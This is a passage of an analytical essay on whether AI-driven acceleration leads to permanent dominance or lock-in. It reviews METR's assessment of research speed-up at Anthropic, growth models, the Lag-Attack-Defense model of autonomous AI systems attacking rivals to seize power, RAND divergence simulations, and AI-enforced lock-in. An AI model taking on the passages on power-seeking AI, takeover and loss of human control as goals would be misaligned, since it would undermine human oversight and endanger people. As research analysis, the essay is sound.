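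METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer and more direct evidence. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing data on performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR cautions that AI can't yet make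 highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*).

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 5.5 had, six weeks earlier, given a figure of at least 1.5.

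The confidence interval for the 1.9 figure understates its uncertainty. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the sample includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

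Even if the 1.9 figure were certain, it would not show that r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would happen without growth in staff, chips and other outside inputs, and at Anthropic those inputs kept growing. A useful tool can also speed up research once without strengthening the feedback. If r is 0.8 and a new tool doubles the speed of all research, ten doublings take 10 years instead of 20, but each still takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

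Showing that r is above 1 requires evidence that each new generation of AI adds enough to research to outweigh the growing difficulty. The staff surveys provide some evidence of this. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would meet the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model scores no more than about five ECI points higher than Mythos 5. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and labour is only one input to research. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used output data instead. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and he calculates that coding agents alone at least doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes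 that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

AI progress can also accelerate without recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviews the technical literature and concludes that existing studies don't yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement, although in limited settings some systems have improved how they produce their own updates.

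### How wide the range of outcomes is

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what different strengths of feedback would mean over decades. He borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and defines it as the gain that better AI brings to research, times the share of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later systems. If the delay between one system and the next is short, this threshold is the same as r = 1. A long delay limits the speed of progress, because a company can't benefit from a successor it hasn't finished building.

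In the scenarios below, he varies only the strength of the gain. He assumes that AGI lies halfway between present capability and a fixed ceiling, that superintelligence lies four-fifths of the way to that ceiling, and that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback.

| Scenario | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
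| Weakly self-amplifying | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

These numbers are not forecasts, and no data yet establish how strong the gain is. But they show that we might learn little from the arrival of AGI about how soon superintelligence will follow. The wait for AGI is about five times shorter in the rapid transition than under smooth scaling, while the gap between AGI and superintelligence is more than a hundred times shorter. In the smooth case the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the weakly self-amplifying case the reproduction number rises above 1 but drops back below it well before AGI. Stronger feedback makes progress faster but doesn't take it further, because all the scenarios approach the same ceiling.

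Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind allow for an equally wide range of outcomes in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each equal step in capability needs exponentially more compute, capability would rise only linearly. If capability grows in proportion to compute, it would rise exponentially. Self-improvement could add hyperbolic growth, the case where r is above 1, though they expect friction in any finite system to turn that growth into an S-curve.

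Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding computing power and AI agents brings more waste and repetition. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it has not seen progress flatten so far, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes full self-improvement as "not inevitable". The lack of flattening is weak evidence against a stall, because in a growth spurt, or in Burtsev's temporary takeoff, progress would also be fast until shortly before it slowed.

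### Whether faster means more extreme

Suppose r does stay above 1 for a while, and AI makes everything happen ten times as fast, including accidents, attacks, defence and negotiation. In the worked example with an unregulated and a regulated state, each step would last a year instead of a decade, and the average time in the middle would fall from 94 years to 9.4. But 57 per cent of the possible histories would still end in lock-in, and an unregulated world would still have an even chance of adopting common rules before it left the middle. A middle state whose exit rate fell quickly enough from step to step could still last for ever. A uniform speed-up therefore matters a great deal to someone planning for the next 30 years, but it doesn't make any avoidable ending unavoidable.

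An uneven speed-up can lower the chance that an unregulated world adopts rules in time. If exits from the middle become ten times as frequent while governments agree on rules no faster than before, that chance drops from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. The attractor-state argument needs a reason to expect this kind of imbalance.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate most in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, and less in messier work. Diplomacy is messier work, since nobody can quickly check whether a treaty will hold. But some defence is work that should accelerate quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs. An attacker could use the same ability, so the outcome depends on who finds the flaws first and how quickly everyone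 installs the repairs.

Fast progress could also widen the gaps between actors until one of them dominates. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power. With r above 1, even if the leader is only a few months ahead, the ratio of its capability to its rivals' keeps growing unless they can copy its advances. But Burtsev's model shows that a faster transition can also be a more equal one. When he assumes that laboratories share little, their capabilities diverge, and the first superintelligence arrives about six years after the first AGI. When he assumes that they share a lot, their capabilities stay closer together and superintelligence follows AGI in under three years, even though he sets research effort 20 per cent lower and no laboratory could sustain the acceleration alone.

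METR's assessment gives only indirect evidence about gaps between companies. The figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the sample includes other companies' models. This could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead, or that the sample lacks those companies' best unreleased models, since METR investigated only Anthropic. The gap between Anthropic and everyone outside it is clearer. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026 and that such models are behind the acceleration. A government that judges AI by the products on sale may be regulating systems that have already been surpassed.

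People could also lose control of the AI systems. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a capability-control gap as the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor, limit and interrupt them. They point out that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since safeguards may have started with a large margin, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous. So anyone who argues that rapid self-improvement will lead to catastrophe also has to show that the margin will run out.

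How companies treat human review could show whether that is happening. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. In Burtsev's terms, slow review reduces the share of each gain that reaches the next system, which holds the reproduction number down. Review is also a safeguard, so a company that drops it to go faster strengthens the feedback but weakens its own control. A company that finds a reliable way to automate review might strengthen both.

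Institutions may also fail to keep up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge in power, which they could use to capture institutions before anyone responds. That could lead directly to lock-in. But politics can also slow AI down. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and if progress still depends on computing power, such cancellations slow everyone down.

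### If progress levels off

Slower progress could help the middle last longer, but wouldn't by itself make it permanent. Suppose that each doubling of capability brings new dangers with a 5 per cent chance of ending the middle state, and that nothing else can end it. With one doubling a year, the middle has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century. At r = 0.8, there are only about 20 doublings in that century, so the chance is 36 per cent. But the doublings never stop, so the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 16 per cent, and over longer periods it falls towards zero.

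A ceiling on capability changes this. If capability can double only 20 times, the middle has a 36 per cent chance of lasting for ever, whether the world reaches the ceiling in 7 years at r = 1.2 or in a century at r = 0.8. That chance depends on the total amount of dangerous change, not its speed. Speed would matter if people used the extra time from a slower approach to make each doubling safer. A ceiling might also leave rivals in a balance that none of them can upset.

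Genewein and colleagues describe why existing capabilities could go on causing trouble, whereas the calculation includes only the danger from new ones. Even if the best systems stopped improving, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of running them by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars in computing power today would cost about 250,000 dollars in six years and just under 1,000 dollars in ten. More people could then afford both the defences and the weapons of a great power.

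A levelling-off might not last either. Burtsev's ceiling applies to one way of building AI, and a new method could raise it and start another spurt of progress. The effect of a levelling-off also depends on when it happens. It removes one source of disruption if several actors are still close together, but if one of them has already taken control, it helps that actor stay in power.

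## How to test whether an early lead becomes permanent

A company or state that leads in AI ends the middle state only if it can turn its lead into power that no rival can later take away. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines in *Superintelligence* as one that would let the leader "achieve complete world domination". The definition depends on what the leader could do, so no particular number of months or benchmark points counts as decisive. The lead required might be small or very large, depending on how strong the defences against it are.

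### Who expects the first actor to win

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a survey of expert statements by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build superintelligent AI will gain a permanent advantage. On this view, AI systems first take over AI research, after which the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that rivals can't match, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, large coordinated drone swarms, or shields against weapons of mass destruction. With these, the leader could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, or threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes for good.

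Amadori and colleagues find the doctrine, or parts of it, in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, and an essay on export controls by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some proponents hope that no strike will be necessary, because a coalition of democracies could stay ahead and use its lead to negotiate limits on the spread of AI. They propose this as a goal and don't predict it, and they consider China a serious contender.

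The survey doesn't count how many experts hold each view, and its authors work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, so it is better evidence of what the doctrine claims than of how widely experts accept it. Amodei also appears in the survey as an example of the opposing "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will take over most jobs but leave separate states and a recognisable economy in place.

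The dominance doctrine assumes that the winner can control its own AI. People who doubt this expect the same race to end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. The exit premise can hold in either case, because dominance and loss of control would both end the middle state. It depends on whether the leader pulls further ahead and can disarm its rivals before they protect themselves.

### Whether the leader can strike before a rival is ready

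The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of the second question, the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Its actors are AI systems that pursue power on their own account, not companies or governments. The model has four quantities, all measured in time:

- Takeoff time is how long a new system needs before it is acting autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
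- Lag time is how much later the second system begins its takeoff than the first.
- Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

The first system attacks as soon as it can, and the second defends as soon as it can. An attack succeeds if the defence isn't finished, and fails if it is. Counting from the start of the first system's takeoff, the attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The defence is ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so one actor wins when

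attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose the leading system's attack takes 30 days to prepare and the second system's defence takes 10. If the second system is 90 days behind, its defence comes 70 days too late and only the leader survives. If it is 10 days behind, its defence is ready 10 days before the attack and both survive. The break-even lag is 20 days, which is the attack time minus the defence time. If defending takes longer than attacking, the second system loses however small its lag is.

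A slow takeoff doesn't protect the second system if both systems take equally long, because takeoff time then cancels out. The result is the same whether takeoff lasts a month or ten years. If the second system learns from the first and gets through takeoff 75 days faster, a 90-day lag shrinks in effect to 15 days, and both survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also mention the possibility that making a system safe slows it down. A careful developer would then face an effective lag longer than the calendar lag.

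After takeoff, faster AI can make a lagging system more vulnerable even if it speeds up attack and defence equally. If better AI cuts the attack time from 30 days to 3 and the defence time from 10 days to 1, the break-even lag (attack time minus defence time) drops from 20 days to 2, and a system that is 10 days behind no longer survives. A shortage of computing power can have the opposite effect. In an example from the paper, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by one day. If a shortage lengthens attack and defence by half but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 126. The slowdown helps the defender only if defending is quicker than attacking to begin with.

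### Where the 0.92 comes from

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to use probabilities instead. Lag, attack time and defence time can be ranked by length in six ways. A single winner is certain in the four rankings where attack time isn't the longest, while the outcome in the other two depends on the exact times. The probabilities below are the paper's illustration for someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

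| Order, longest first | Probability | Single winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, so the chance of a single winner is at least 0.92. But 0.91 of that comes from the assumption that the lag will probably be longer than the attack time. Someone who expects attacks to take years would get a very different number from the same model. In another of the paper's examples, the average lag is 15, the average attack time is 30 and the average defence time is 3, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.003.

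Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, provisionally, that attacks will be quicker than defences, and their evidence comes from cybersecurity. If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, which has a 1 per cent chance. If the defender finds and repairs 95 while the attacker finds only one, the defender's chance of being safe rises to 95 per cent. However, if both sides find 99, the chance falls back to 1 per cent, because the attacker has almost certainly found the one flaw that the defender missed. Heavy investment therefore favours defence only when the defender comes close to repairing every flaw. If AI could find and repair every important flaw before a rival could attack, defence time would in effect be zero.

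The cybersecurity comparison also limits how well the model applies to states. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think disempowering humanity would look more like a conventional war, which their model doesn't naturally describe. A war between two governments with armies, territory and nuclear weapons seems to fit the model no better.

### What the result depends on

The Lag-Attack-Defense model's results depend heavily on its requirement that attacks either certainly succeed or certainly fail. Bostrom thinks the shape of takeoff matters, and gives the example of two projects six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI starts to drive its own improvement. In the model, even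 this large gap in ability is irrelevant, because a finished defence stops any attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that takeoff would matter again if success depended on relative strength. One formula they suggest for the leader's chance of winning is

C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and its rival spend on the conflict, and m sets how much an advantage counts. Take m = 1. If each side's resources double every year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as strong and gives it a 59 per cent chance. If they double every month, the same six months make it 64 times as strong, and its chance is 98 per cent.

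The model also has only one round, and its definition of an attack includes permanent disempowerment. This makes a single winner permanent by definition, so the model assumes the one-way premise instead of testing it. Survival, however, lasts only as long as the defence does. If every new generation of AI starts another round, the chance of a single winner in each round is part of the exit rate, and several actors can survive indefinitely only if that chance falls quickly enough from one round to the next.

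In the basic model, the first system attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax this assumption by letting it weigh the outcomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60, and a failed attack at 0. It attacks only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If a failed attack does the system little harm and is still worth 50, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. If a failed attack is again worth 0 but victory is worth only 70, because the system can get most of what it wants without dominating anyone, the threshold rises to 86 per cent.

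Having more rivals makes attacking even less attractive. A system with a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals has only a 59 per cent chance of defeating them all if the outcomes are independent, though that could rise to nearly 90 per cent if all five run the same vulnerable software. A system that isn't sure it is ahead also has more reason to defend, since a rival might attack first.

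All these versions leave out the possibility of a bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that rivals could hide their strength and couldn't trust each other to keep promises, but accept that large gains from trade might change this and make a multipolar outcome more likely.

### Whether the gap widens or closes

Attack and defence times matter less if the lag is shrinking anyway. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models how an early lead evolves between a leading economy and a follower. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one where economic feedbacks widen the initial lead until the follower can't catch up soon enough to matter. He doesn't claim that such an advantage is permanent or that it brings military control.

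He tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: x for the quality of their AI, z for how widely they use it, and h for the hardware it runs on. All three are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means equality and a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. They change as follows:

dx/dt = φ + λₓx + β × (the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ_z z − τ × (the amount by which z exceeds h, if any)

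dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ_h h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a set period. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. At −0.2, the gap halves in about three and a half years as the follower copies and catches up, while a positive value makes it grow. β represents learning from use, ρ the faster spread of better AI, and τ the drag from too little hardware. The gap in income per person, y, depends on x, on actual use and on ordinary capital, and μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware.

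The simplest case is one with plenty of hardware and capital that adjusts quickly. After the head start fades, the gaps close if λₓ + λ_z is negative and

λₓλ_z > βρ

The left side is the strength of catch-up, and the right side is the strength of the loop in which better AI leads to wider use and wider use leads to better AI. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so the left side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the right side is 0.01 and the log gap eventually halves about every seven years. If both are 0.3, the right side is 0.09 and the log gap eventually doubles about every seven years. The follower copies equally quickly in both cases, but in the second the leader learns faster from using its AI than the follower can copy.

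When hardware is scarce, another loop takes over, in which income buys hardware, hardware allows wider use, and use improves the AI. With fast capital, the gaps then widen if

βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ)

With β at 0.5 and both λs at −0.2, this happens once μ passes about 0.057. Sytsma scales μ to roughly match the share of national income spent on AI infrastructure. The range runs from 0.3 per cent, close to recent global cloud spending, to 10 per cent, which would resemble wartime mobilisation. In this example, the leader would have to spend nearly 6 per cent of its income on AI infrastructure before scarce hardware protected its lead. Slow capital markets delay the income gap but don't stop an AI lead that is already self-reinforcing.

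### What the 4,000 simulations show

Since most of these numbers are unknown, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and drew each uncertain number at random from a wide range. He tested head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow capital. He recorded which runs reached a hundredfold income gap, at which point a leader that spends a tenth of its income on hardware spends ten times the follower's entire annual output.

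| Head start and capital | Gap closes | Gap widens, below 100-fold | 100-fold or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

Making the head start eight times as long barely changes how often the gap closes. It mainly affects how large the gap becomes when it widens. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, by contrast, the length of the lead alone can determine the outcome.

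The percentages are shares of the combinations that Sytsma sampled, not probabilities of real outcomes. He sampled λₓ from −0.30 to 0.50 and treats every positive value as an intelligence explosion, because the lead in AI quality then reinforces itself. Five-eighths of that range is positive. With his other ranges, every run with a positive λₓ diverges, so about 62 per cent of the runs diverge by construction. A researcher who considered explosions unlikely and sampled accordingly would get far fewer divergent runs.

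Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.50 on an estimate by Eth and Davidson that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months and that automated research could speed this up three to six times. At four times the speed, the logarithm of efficiency would grow by an extra 4.2 a year. He assumes that half of this counts towards overall quality and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied the rest, which leaves about 0.5. People who expect rivals to catch up and people who expect dominance disagree about how much of the speed-up the leader would keep.

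The calculated difference in growth rates would widen the log gap by 0.5 every year. But the model multiplies λₓ by the existing gap, so a wide gap grows faster than a narrow one. If the leader starts with a log gap of 0.5, or 65 per cent ahead, and nothing else acts on AI quality, its AI becomes a hundred times better than its rival's in about eight years with a steady difference, and in about four and a half years in the model. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap could become very large but remain finite, rather than growing without limit.

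He concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary. For the attractor-state argument, this means that evidence against recursive self-improvement wouldn't rule out a runaway leader. In his clearest example, all three gaps shrink quickly if left alone, and AI is only about as productive as a person. With β and ρ both at 0.9, the income gap still becomes enormous within 20 years.

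In the simulations, however, explosions account for nearly all the extreme results. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an explosion, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and 2 came from the loop between use and quality alone. Based on the sampling ranges, we would expect roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, so only about one in 18 of those reached a hundredfold gap. Many more diverged slowly. Among all the diverging runs that stayed below a hundredfold gap, the leader's income after 20 years was on average about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. That is a decisive advantage by the report's definition, but it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary inequality between countries, and a gap of that size could easily exist in a middle state.

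Even with an explosion, the runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to get there. Reaching it through hardware reinvestment usually took longer. For much of that time, several governments could still hold power, and the follower could act.

### Whether the follower can still respond

Sytsma tests two policy responses that begin when the leader's income reaches five times the follower's. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and ability to expand. Ecosystem containment limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

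| Policy and strength | With an explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helps most when there is an explosion. In those runs, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower starts early, but that share falls quickly as the follower waits. When denial began at a fivefold gap and failed to prevent a hundredfold one, it delayed the hundredfold gap by 1.3 years on average, compared with 6.9 years in runs without an explosion.

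Sytsma concludes that, in general, timing may matter more than force, but his results support this better for explosions than for slower divergence. Without an explosion, strong denial works almost equally well over a range of early starting points, and at the fivefold gap, moving from weak to strong denial triples the success rate. These figures also come from only about 80 runs.

The bleak results for explosions are partly due to how mild the simulated policies are. Medium denial lowers λₓ by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06. If λₓ is 0.30, strong denial only lowers it to 0.24, and the lead continues to reinforce itself. The simulations don't include a blockade that cuts off most of the leader's new chips or a theft of its best model, either of which could have a much larger effect. They also leave out alliances, changes in institutions and any failure to control the AI. A follower that can't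 win economically might still have nuclear weapons, so a hundredfold income gap doesn't by itself give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

### What a lead of a few months can show

A short lead on public benchmarks doesn't rule out a decisive advantage in either model. Suppose the best AI system is three months ahead of its closest rival and the top place changes hands twice a year. This would be real evidence that gaps in AI quality currently tend to close, or in Sytsma's terms that λₓ is negative. But in one model, three months was more than enough for a single winner when an attack took 30 days and a defence 10. In the other, a three-month head start was enough for a hundredfold gap in about two-fifths of the simulations.

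In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the outcome depends on the lag when an attack first becomes possible. If the leader keeps changing until then, there can still be a winner, though it may be hard to predict who.

The past is also a poor guide to what happens once AI does the research. Suppose the leader automates its research and makes it ten times as fast, and its rival does the same three months later. By then, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old speed. The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, so a chart of release dates would show no change, but the gap between them has grown from three months of progress at the old speed to 30. The rival could close some of that gap by copying, but it is unknown how much it could copy if the leader stopped publishing and stopped selling its best systems. Public scores also leave out unreleased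 models, so they may understate the gap between developers or hide a change of leader.

The link between a better model and military power is even looser. Suppose an attack requires a new drone fleet and takes 1,000 days to prepare, while the matching defence takes 800. A rival that is 90 days behind has its defence ready after 890 days and survives. But if a cyberattack takes 30 days and the defence takes 10, the same rival is ready only after 100 days, which is too late. Benchmark scores don't measure these times. Estimating them requires knowledge of factories, stockpiles, computer networks and how quickly people install repairs.

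Hardware also takes longer to copy than software. Sytsma based his catch-up rates for hardware on the time it takes to build chip factories (2.5 to 6.5 years) and data centres (1.25 to 5.5 years). He based his rate for the spread of AI on smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 per cent adoption. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could let a follower close a gap in quality within days of their release. But if the follower has too few chips to run them widely, it gains little income or experience. A country that is three months behind in models could be several years behind in the data centres that would run its defence.

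## How to test whether lock-in and extinction cannot be undone

An actor that defeats all its rivals ends the middle state, but perhaps only for a while, since the great empires of the past all fell. Defenders of the one-way premise therefore have to explain what could keep such an actor in power for thousands or millions of years.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues in detail that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It mostly leaves aside how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

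### How an institution run by AI could keep its goals

The founders first have to record what they want. Written rules don't record enough. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a dilemma raised by a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that has talked through at length with the founders how their rules apply to difficult cases.

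The record then has to survive. Computers store such a mind as discrete numbers, so they can copy it exactly. If damage to the copies is random, a majority vote among them restores the original. Voting also protects calculations from errors, and Finnveden and colleagues cite results in which the hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lengthening a computation from a billion steps to a million billion would then take only about two-thirds more hardware per step.

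Keeping copies far apart protects against larger accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each data centre with a copy has a 1 per cent chance per month of burning down, and that the institution rebuilds it within the month. With three centres, all of them burn down in the same month about once in 83,000 years, and with six, about once in 83 billion years. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack is then likely to destroy every copy.

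Error correction protects stored data, but it doesn't stop an AI system from changing as it learns. A system that runs a power grid 5,000 years from now will need to know things the founders didn't, and learning them might alter its goals. So for any important or unfamiliar decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system, tells it only what it needs to know and asks for its judgement. The institution can also give several copies the facts in different orders, in case the order affects their judgement. Systems that need long experience work under supervisors with less experience, who can veto anything catastrophic. The institution often resets other systems to a state it has already tested.

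Finally, the institution has to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of permanently ending human civilisation. At that rate, the chance over a million years would be about 63 per cent. But asteroids and volcanoes threaten people mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun and kills plants, and AI systems running on nuclear power could keep operating without sunlight.

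Coups usually need soldiers who take part or stand aside, and loyal AI systems would do neither. The institution could also assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour, so watching one person round the clock would have cost about 88,000 dollars a year. If computing prices fell tenfold each decade, which is towards the low end of the range that Finnveden and colleagues cite, the annual cost would drop below 900 dollars in 20 years. They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

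### What has to be true for this to work

Finnveden and colleagues attach several conditions:

- AI systems can do every task that the institution depends on, at least as well and as cheaply as people.
- Developers have learned to make these systems pursue the intended goals. Systems of human-level ability are enough, and an institution without competitors can afford slow and expensive safety methods.
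- The institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and aims to keep it.
- It is willing to pay for stability, which might mean banning some ideas or technologies.
- No stronger alien civilisation arrives, and usable resources don't run out.

They consider the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure about keeping AI systems faithful to their goals. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by halting all growth and research. To last for billions of years, the institution would have to leave the planet, since changes in the sun will kill all complex life within one or two billion years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, but they defend only a probability of at least 20 per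 cent as fairly robust.

If developers never learn to control the goals of AI systems, this kind of lock-in fails. Finnveden and colleagues think that failure would more likely lead to AI systems with unintended goals ruling the world than to ordinary politics continuing.

Centralisation also creates a weakness. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about suppressing enemies is cybersecurity, because under a single authority a hack might cause worldwide damage that it couldn't cause in a more divided world.

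An institution's goals could also come into conflict. For example, it might aim to stay in power, obey its citizens and not interfere with their beliefs. If a new technology leads the citizens to want a different government, the institution has to give up one of those aims. It might give up power, so founders who cared about more than power would be building a less certain lock-in.

### How short-term power becomes long-term power

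In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds mechanisms that don't require a perfect institution at the start. One is long life. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained a close imitation of it, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design their successors, and most of the population, to support the regime. Such a dictatorship might need no surveillance, because nobody in it would want to rebel.

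People might also modify themselves. A religious zealot could choose to make his faith immune to all future evidence, and someone who adopts a preference for keeping his preferences is unlikely to reverse the change. MacAskill expects rulers to face fewer surprises, too. Better forecasting would prevent many of their mistakes, and if society eventually discovered every major technology, no further invention could disrupt the existing order.

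A new regime doesn't need all of this at once. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more, and so on. The point of no return could therefore come long before the technology for permanent control exists.

Whether this process leads to a permanent state depends on the risk at each stage. Suppose that each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and has a 10 per cent chance of failing. The regime then has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, which take about 10,000 years, and a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 stages, which take about 10 million. At this constant risk, it is certain to end eventually. If the risk instead halves at every stage, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the regime has an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

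The same mathematics applies to a middle state whose exit rate falls over time. Anyone who thinks a dictatorship could learn to protect itself quickly enough, but a group of rival powers could not, needs a reason for the difference. Finnveden and colleagues give the reason that a dominant institution has a single set of goals, loyal agents and no equals. They don't show that these advantages are necessary for learning to do so.

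### Why a locked-in world might still be able to change

Ord describes lock-in as making key features of a civilisation almost impossible to change. MacAskill thinks this misses some of the most important cases. If a ruler could change the system at any time but never wants to, the future is just as settled.

He also considers defining lock-in as any state that is very likely to persist. But this definition would include a pleasant and free society that lasted for thousands of years if we describe states loosely, and exclude a society in an endless cycle of boom and bust if we describe them strictly. He therefore prefers the definition by Finnveden and colleagues, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run drops sharply.

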